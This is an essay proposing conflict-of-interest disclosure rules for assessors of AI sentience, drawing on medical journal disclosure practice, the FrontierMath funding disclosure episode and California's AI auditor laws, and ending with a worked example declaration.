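There seems to be no standard for which interests people should declare when they assess AI sentience. Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for organisations that study AI consciousness, covering research aims, development, gradual progress, knowledge sharing and public communication, but none mentions conflicts of interest. Research on disclosure in other fields is enough to draft a rule, although the evidence for some parts of the rule is much better than for others.

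The rule should apply to everyone who publishes an assessment of a particular AI system, including a developer's own staff when they report welfare findings in a system card.

### What to declare

Medical journals have the most experience with declarations. In 2009 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors, introduced a common form for authors. *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals* lists the four kinds of information it collected:

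- ties to companies that supported the work
- ties in the past 36 months to other companies with an interest in the subject
- similar financial ties of the author's spouse and children under 18
- relevant non-financial ties

The ICMJE disclosure form is more useful for identifying which ties to declare than for showing how large they are. On one version (ICMJE, 2020), authors ticked boxes for financial relationships "regardless of amount", so a $500 lecture fee and a $500,000 consultancy could look the same.

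People who assess AI sentience should disclose the amount, date and purpose of each payment, and the share of their income it made up. A $50,000 contract is minor for a university but could keep a two-person nonprofit open. Readers can't allow for a payment's influence without knowing its size, though there is little evidence on how well they use the amounts.

Developers can also support researchers with computing power. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, shows how to declare this support in *Financial Transparency*. It lists access to OpenAI products worth about $120,000 in 2026, credits worth about $100,000 from Google in 2025, and credits worth about $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024.

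Shares need their own line on a disclosure form because a finding could change their value. If a government restricted the sale of a model after an assessor judged it sentient, the developer's shares would probably fall and a rival's might rise. The form should cover shares held by the assessor, her close family and her employer. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, discloses that Epoch invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks. The evidence that a stake can bias people is good, but there is much less evidence that declaring shares helps readers. Disclosure may still help by prompting assessors to sell shares they would rather not declare.

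Past employment is easy to list. ICMJE's form covered the previous 36 months, and a framework published by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) covers the previous 24. An assessor should also declare any job offers or talks about future work, because developers hire from the small group of organisations that study their models, and she may hope for such a job. No experiment on disclosure seems to have covered expected jobs, so this rule relies on the general finding that people lean towards conclusions that would benefit them.

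Conditions of access are harder to find in existing disclosure forms. The closest entry is a line in an ICMJE draft for "equipment, materials, drugs, writing, or other services". An assessor should say what she could examine, for how long, and whether the developer could end her access or refuse it next time. The evidence that access biases assessors is only circumstantial, but readers also need this information to know what she couldn't test.

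Requiring assessors to disclose a developer's right to review or block findings has better support, from the selective reporting of drug trials. An assessor should state whether the developer could delay, change or stop publication, and what changes it requested. Some requests will be reasonable. Butlin and Lappas argue that a team that believed it had built a conscious system should not usually publish the full technical details, since others could copy the system and mistreat it. A developer could ask an assessor to withhold details for the same reason. The assessor can leave them out and state what kind of material she omitted and why.

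Only the developer can fill in the line on training. It should say whether it trained the model to deny being conscious, to claim it, or to express uncertainty, and should publish examples of the training material. Butlin and Lappas prefer chatbots that express uncertainty to chatbots that insist they can't be conscious. They may be right, but an assessor needs to know about such training before she treats the model's uncertainty as evidence. The argument for this line is strong, although medicine offers no precedent for it, since patients aren't trained to describe their condition in a particular way.

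The last disclosure rule, which covers prior public commitments, has the weakest support. It says an assessor should list publications in which she has already taken a side on whether systems like the one she is assessing are sentient.

### Who benefits from which answer

A separate line should state which conclusion would benefit the person disclosing, for example, "A low estimate would help my employer release this model on time." As the log-odds example showed, the direction of a bias can matter more than its existence. This argument is mathematical and holds as long as readers discount in roughly the right way. No experiment has tested such a line in assessments of AI.

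In an editorial on its redesigned disclosure form, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) explained that authors would list their relationships and readers would judge which might be conflicts. Authors would no longer make that judgment themselves. The committee also added a checklist to reduce accidental and deliberate omissions.

It makes sense to collect the facts first, but readers of a sentience assessment also need a separate line saying whether the assessor's interests favor a high or a low estimate. An assessor who doesn't know which her funder would prefer should describe the interests on each side. Because she may also get the direction wrong, whoever publishes the declaration should be able to add a different view.

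### When to disclose

Assessors need to know about the disclosure rule before they accept a conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure improved advice mainly because many advisers turned down conflicts they would have had to reveal. This finding is some of the best experimental support for any part of the rule, although the experiments used a guessing game.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. It did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the problems. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that the delay had been a mistake. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems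 and solutions.

Because the disclosure came late, mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI couldn't make that choice, and people who read about the benchmark in November had no reason to ask who else had seen the answers. The delay doesn't show that o3's score was wrong. If every publisher of benchmarks had already required prompt disclosure, Epoch could have told OpenAI that it couldn't accept secrecy. Without such a rule, Epoch had to negotiate disclosure with a company that was paying it.

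Epoch AI now commits to disclosing both research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. When choosing partners, Epoch also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Its funding page gives amounts for nearly all listed donations, but the entry for its work with OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 is only "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark", with no sum and no description of what OpenAI could see. A sentience assessor who copied this format would omit two of the facts that readers most need.

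The declaration should also go on the first page, above the summary, so that readers see it before the findings, since people tend to hold on to a belief after they learn that its source was unreliable. The evidence for early disclosure is modest, though, because it made little difference to the Cleveland Clinic's patients or to peer reviewers.

### Who publishes and checks declarations

Someone other than the assessor should publish the declaration, mainly so that they can check that it is true. Third-party disclosure also eased social pressure in the die-roll experiments, but readers of a report feel little of that pressure.

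There is good evidence from medicine that disclosures need to be checked, since authors' declarations often don't match the payments listed in Open Payments. Researchers discovered this because companies had reported the payments separately. AI developers should also publish a list of everything they give to people who assess their models, so that a checker can compare it with the assessors' declarations.

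Disclosure rules are easy to ignore when no one checks compliance. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025) point out in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* that ICMJE and similar bodies have no mechanism for enforcing their guidelines. In May 2025, ICMJE stopped keeping a list of the journals that claim to follow its recommendations.

Failing to disclose a conflict of interest should carry a penalty, such as a public correction or, in a serious case, removal from a register of recognised assessors. The main support for this is Church and Kuang's small experiment on sanctions, where punishment could be accurate only because the experimenters knew the right answer. Nobody knows whether a model is sentient, so penalising assessors for wrong conclusions is impractical. Penalising omissions is still practical, because a checker can find out whether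 a developer paid an assessor $50,000.

### What California's laws cover

In September 2026 California enacted AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors from 2029. Some of its terms would suit sentience assessors well. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although it can accept reasonable pay for the audit. It can't evaluate its own work. The people doing the audit can't seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit, and the auditor can't assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

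The law doesn't currently apply to assessments of sentience. An outside assessor might fit its broad definition of an AI auditor, but its duties apply only to "covered" audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A study of whether Claude can suffer would count as a covered audit only if California required developers to have controls for sentience.

AB 1405 is also a stronger model for independence than for disclosure. Auditors must register their contact details, certifications and procedures for publication, but not their financial ties. They give their audit reports to the company but do not have to publish them. The most useful disclosure term requires auditors to describe any important gaps in their access to evidence or systems.

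A companion law, SB 813, handles financial conflicts of interest better. It directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations can charge market rates to the companies they assess, but can't accept pay that depends on the results. They must report relevant changes in their funding to the agency and the Legislature every year. The agency must also consider false statements in their disclosures when deciding whether to suspend them.

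This law probably doesn't cover sentience either, because it concerns risks from an AI system, while sentience assessments are partly about risks to the system itself. Developers also don't have to hire any of these organisations. An earlier version of the law excluded organisations that depended financially on the company being assessed. The final version mentions only operational and management dependence, and requires that financial relationships don't affect an organisation's judgment. An organisation that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore still qualify.

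Since neither law applies, the field would need its own register. A scientific society or a university could run one, and journals, conferences and developers could agree to cite only registered assessments. Whoever ran the register would also have to declare its funding.

### Closing the gaps

Assessors and developers could respond to a narrow disclosure rule as the insurance agents in India did, by switching to something it doesn't cover. A developer could offer computing credits if the rule covered only cash, or pay the lead author's employer if only the lead author had to declare. The evidence comes from another industry, but the same incentive exists in AI sentience assessment.

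Gifts that pass through another organisation are the hardest to trace. MATS names both the donor and the intermediary, listing $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving "via National Philanthropic Trust". If it left out Coefficient Giving, readers would learn only which charity had sent the money. Assessors should declare the original source whenever they know it, and say so when they don't know it.

Minimum amounts create another gap. Epoch lists donations of $70,000 or more and may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. That is sensible for an organisation with tens of millions of dollars, but under the same rule an individual assessor could receive $29,000 from a developer every few months without disclosing it. The minimum for individuals should be low, perhaps $1,000, and should apply to the year's total from each source. A low minimum makes declarations longer, so they should list the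 largest ties first.

### A weak and a strong declaration

Suppose an assessor, Joan Pereira, estimates a 5% chance that a new model from the developer Tarnbrook is sentient (both names are invented). A weak declaration might read, "Dr Pereira has received research support from Tarnbrook. The views in this report are her own." This declaration is true and resembles many real ones. The table gives a strong declaration.

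| Line | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Who benefits | A low estimate would help Tarnbrook release the model in March. It would also agree with my earlier work. |
| Money | Tarnbrook paid me $60,000 in August 2026 for this assessment, about 30% of my income that year. The fee did not depend on my findings. |
| Shares | None in any AI developer, including my family's. |
| Employment | I worked for Tarnbrook until June 2024. We have not discussed a future job. |
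| Access | I could talk to the unreleased model for six weeks, but not examine its internal workings. Tarnbrook could end my access at any time. |
| Publication | Tarnbrook could request changes but not block the report. It asked me to cut the section on distress in long conversations, and I refused. |
| Training | Tarnbrook says it trained the model to deny being conscious. It did not show me the training examples. |
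| Public positions | I argued in a 2023 paper that language models can't be sentient. |

A reader of the weak declaration knows that the assessor has a tie but not which way it might bias her. Suppose he starts from a credence of 10%, with the same uncertainty as in the earlier log-odds example. If he assumes that the bias could go either way, her report of 5% lowers his credence to about 8%. From the strong declaration, he learns that her interests favour a low estimate. If he expects them to have lowered her log-odds by 1, her report should raise his credence slightly, to about 12%, because she said 5% despite having several reasons to say "almost certainly not".

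A declaration of interests can't show how much an assessor's ties biased their judgment. Researchers could learn something about this by collecting many declarations and comparing assessors with different ties who studied the same model. The comparison would show how far the groups' conclusions differed, though not which group was right. The Cochrane review made a similar comparison for drug trials.

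Other people can use the strong declaration without doing any arithmetic. A journalist can turn to the section that Tarnbrook wanted to cut. Another researcher can give little weight to the model's denials, because Tarnbrook trained it to make them, and can ask for the internal access that Pereira lacked. The checker can compare Pereira's $60,000 with Tarnbrook's list of payments. Judging by the peer reviewers, most readers will probably do none of this, so the strong declaration mainly helps people who are already looking for problems.

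### Are non-financial interests too vague?

Critics could object that the category of "prior public commitments" will expand until every belief counts as a conflict. The medical editors ran into this problem early, with a 2009 form that included specific questions about non-financial ties. They replaced those questions with a single open one about other relationships or activities that readers might think had influenced the work, partly because it was less intrusive (ICMJE, 2010). Each author then had to decide what was relevant, and in the later redesign the editors tried to take that decision away from authors again.

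Bauer and colleagues reviewed 206 publications on non-financial conflicts in medical research and found that about 96% accepted them as conflicts of interest. But nearly half were opinion pieces, editorials or letters, and people who consider the idea meaningless have less reason to write about it. The figure reflects these writers' opinions and is not evidence that such conflicts bias research.

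Some in the minority say that such interests are part of doing research and nobody can remove them. Others say that the term is so broad that it becomes another word for bias, that the interests don't push people in a consistent direction, or that few studies have examined their effects. Bero and Grundy make some of the same points, which apply better to ambition or attachment to one's own theory than to a published claim.

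Several proposals define which interests an author should declare. One covers anything that would make a reasonable person doubt the work, or would embarrass the author if it came out later. A narrower proposal covers only interests that are pertinent, substantial and immutable. For example, an author might have to declare religious views in a paper on assisted dying, but not in most others.

By that stricter test, an assessor of AI sentience who believes that only beings with souls can have experiences should probably say so. But asking people about their religion is intrusive, and nobody could verify their answers. Asking only about public activities, such as publications, campaigns and positions in advocacy groups, would be better. This would miss some strong private beliefs, but assessors could answer the question and others could check their answers.

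Bauer and colleagues describe three articles on abortion that Sage journals retracted, partly because authors who had declared no conflict of interest had ties to anti-abortion organisations. Reviewers also found serious errors in the methods and data, so it's unclear how much the undisclosed ties contributed to the retractions.

### Are honest assessors punished?

Because of the disclosure penalty that Sah and Feiler found, an assessor who completes every line of a disclosure form could look worse than one who writes a vague sentence. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* treats the appearance of a conflict as being as important as an actual one, which gives honest assessors even more to worry about.

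A standard form should reduce the problem, because everyone has to fill in the same lines, even when the answer is "none". The form's title matters too, and ICMJE proposed dropping "Potential Conflicts of Interest" from the title of its own form because the phrase could suggest that every listed tie was improper. The form could also note which ties are common in the field, since Sah and Feiler's participants were more forgiving when the adviser couldn't control the bonus.

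Checking disclosures matters more than how the rules are worded. Suppose that declaring a tie to a developer would cost an assessor 10% of her income in lost work, and being caught hiding it would cost her 40%. If the chance of getting caught is 15%, hiding the tie costs her 6% on average, so she is better off hiding it. If developers publish their own lists of ties to assessors and the chance rises to 60%, hiding it costs her 24% on average, more than declaring it would.

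Some medical writers have the opposite worry, that declarations become a "conflict confessional" in which people admit to a bias and are then forgiven for it. This resembles moral licensing, in which people feel free to give biased advice because they have warned their audience. Both worries could be right, since readers may distrust some honest assessors while other assessors feel free to slant their reports.

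### What if every expert has ties?

The rule does not exclude people for having ties, and doing so would exclude most of the people who know the subject. According to Bauer and colleagues, the researchers with the fewest non-financial conflicts are also likely to know the least about the question. Similarly, AI researchers with the fewest ties to developers are likely to know the least.

A reader or editor can still combine experts whose ties differ. Butlin and Lappas recommend outside consultants partly because their biases differ from those of people inside the organisation. An editor could pair a researcher funded by a developer with one who has publicly argued that the developer's models may suffer. Two researchers funded by rival developers would be a worse pair, because both companies might prefer the same answer about language models in general.

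Researchers from nearby fields, such as animal sentience, could also take part in assessments. They would need help with the technical details, and whoever helped might influence them. But they would not need a developer's goodwill for their next project.

### When disclosure is not enough

Some conflicts are serious enough that the assessor should step aside even if she has declared them. This applies in four cases:

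- Her pay depends on what she finds.
- She or a close relative owns shares whose value the finding could noticeably change, and won't sell them.
- She is negotiating a job with the developer.
- She would be judging her own work, for example because she helped to train the model to describe its feelings.

California's new laws contain similar limits on pay, jobs and self-review for the auditors they cover. No experiment has compared recusal with disclosure for this kind of judgment. The argument for recusal is that it doesn't rely on readers to correct for the conflict.

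If the developer has the right to block publication, replacing the assessor doesn't help, because her replacement would face the same restriction. The developer has to give up that right, or readers should treat the report as the developer's own.

A developer's staff can't step aside in the same way, since nobody else has seen all the training data and internal tests. Their assessment should come out on the same day as a second one by people with no financial ties to the company. In the experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people discounted conflicted advice properly only if the second opinion arrived with it. Each assessment should have its declaration at the top. A third party should choose and pay the outside assessors, perhaps from a fund that several developers contribute to, and the developer should give them the same access as its own staff.

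The second team would still be studying a model that the developer had trained to talk about itself. To find out how much this training affected the model's answers, the team would also need a version from before the training.
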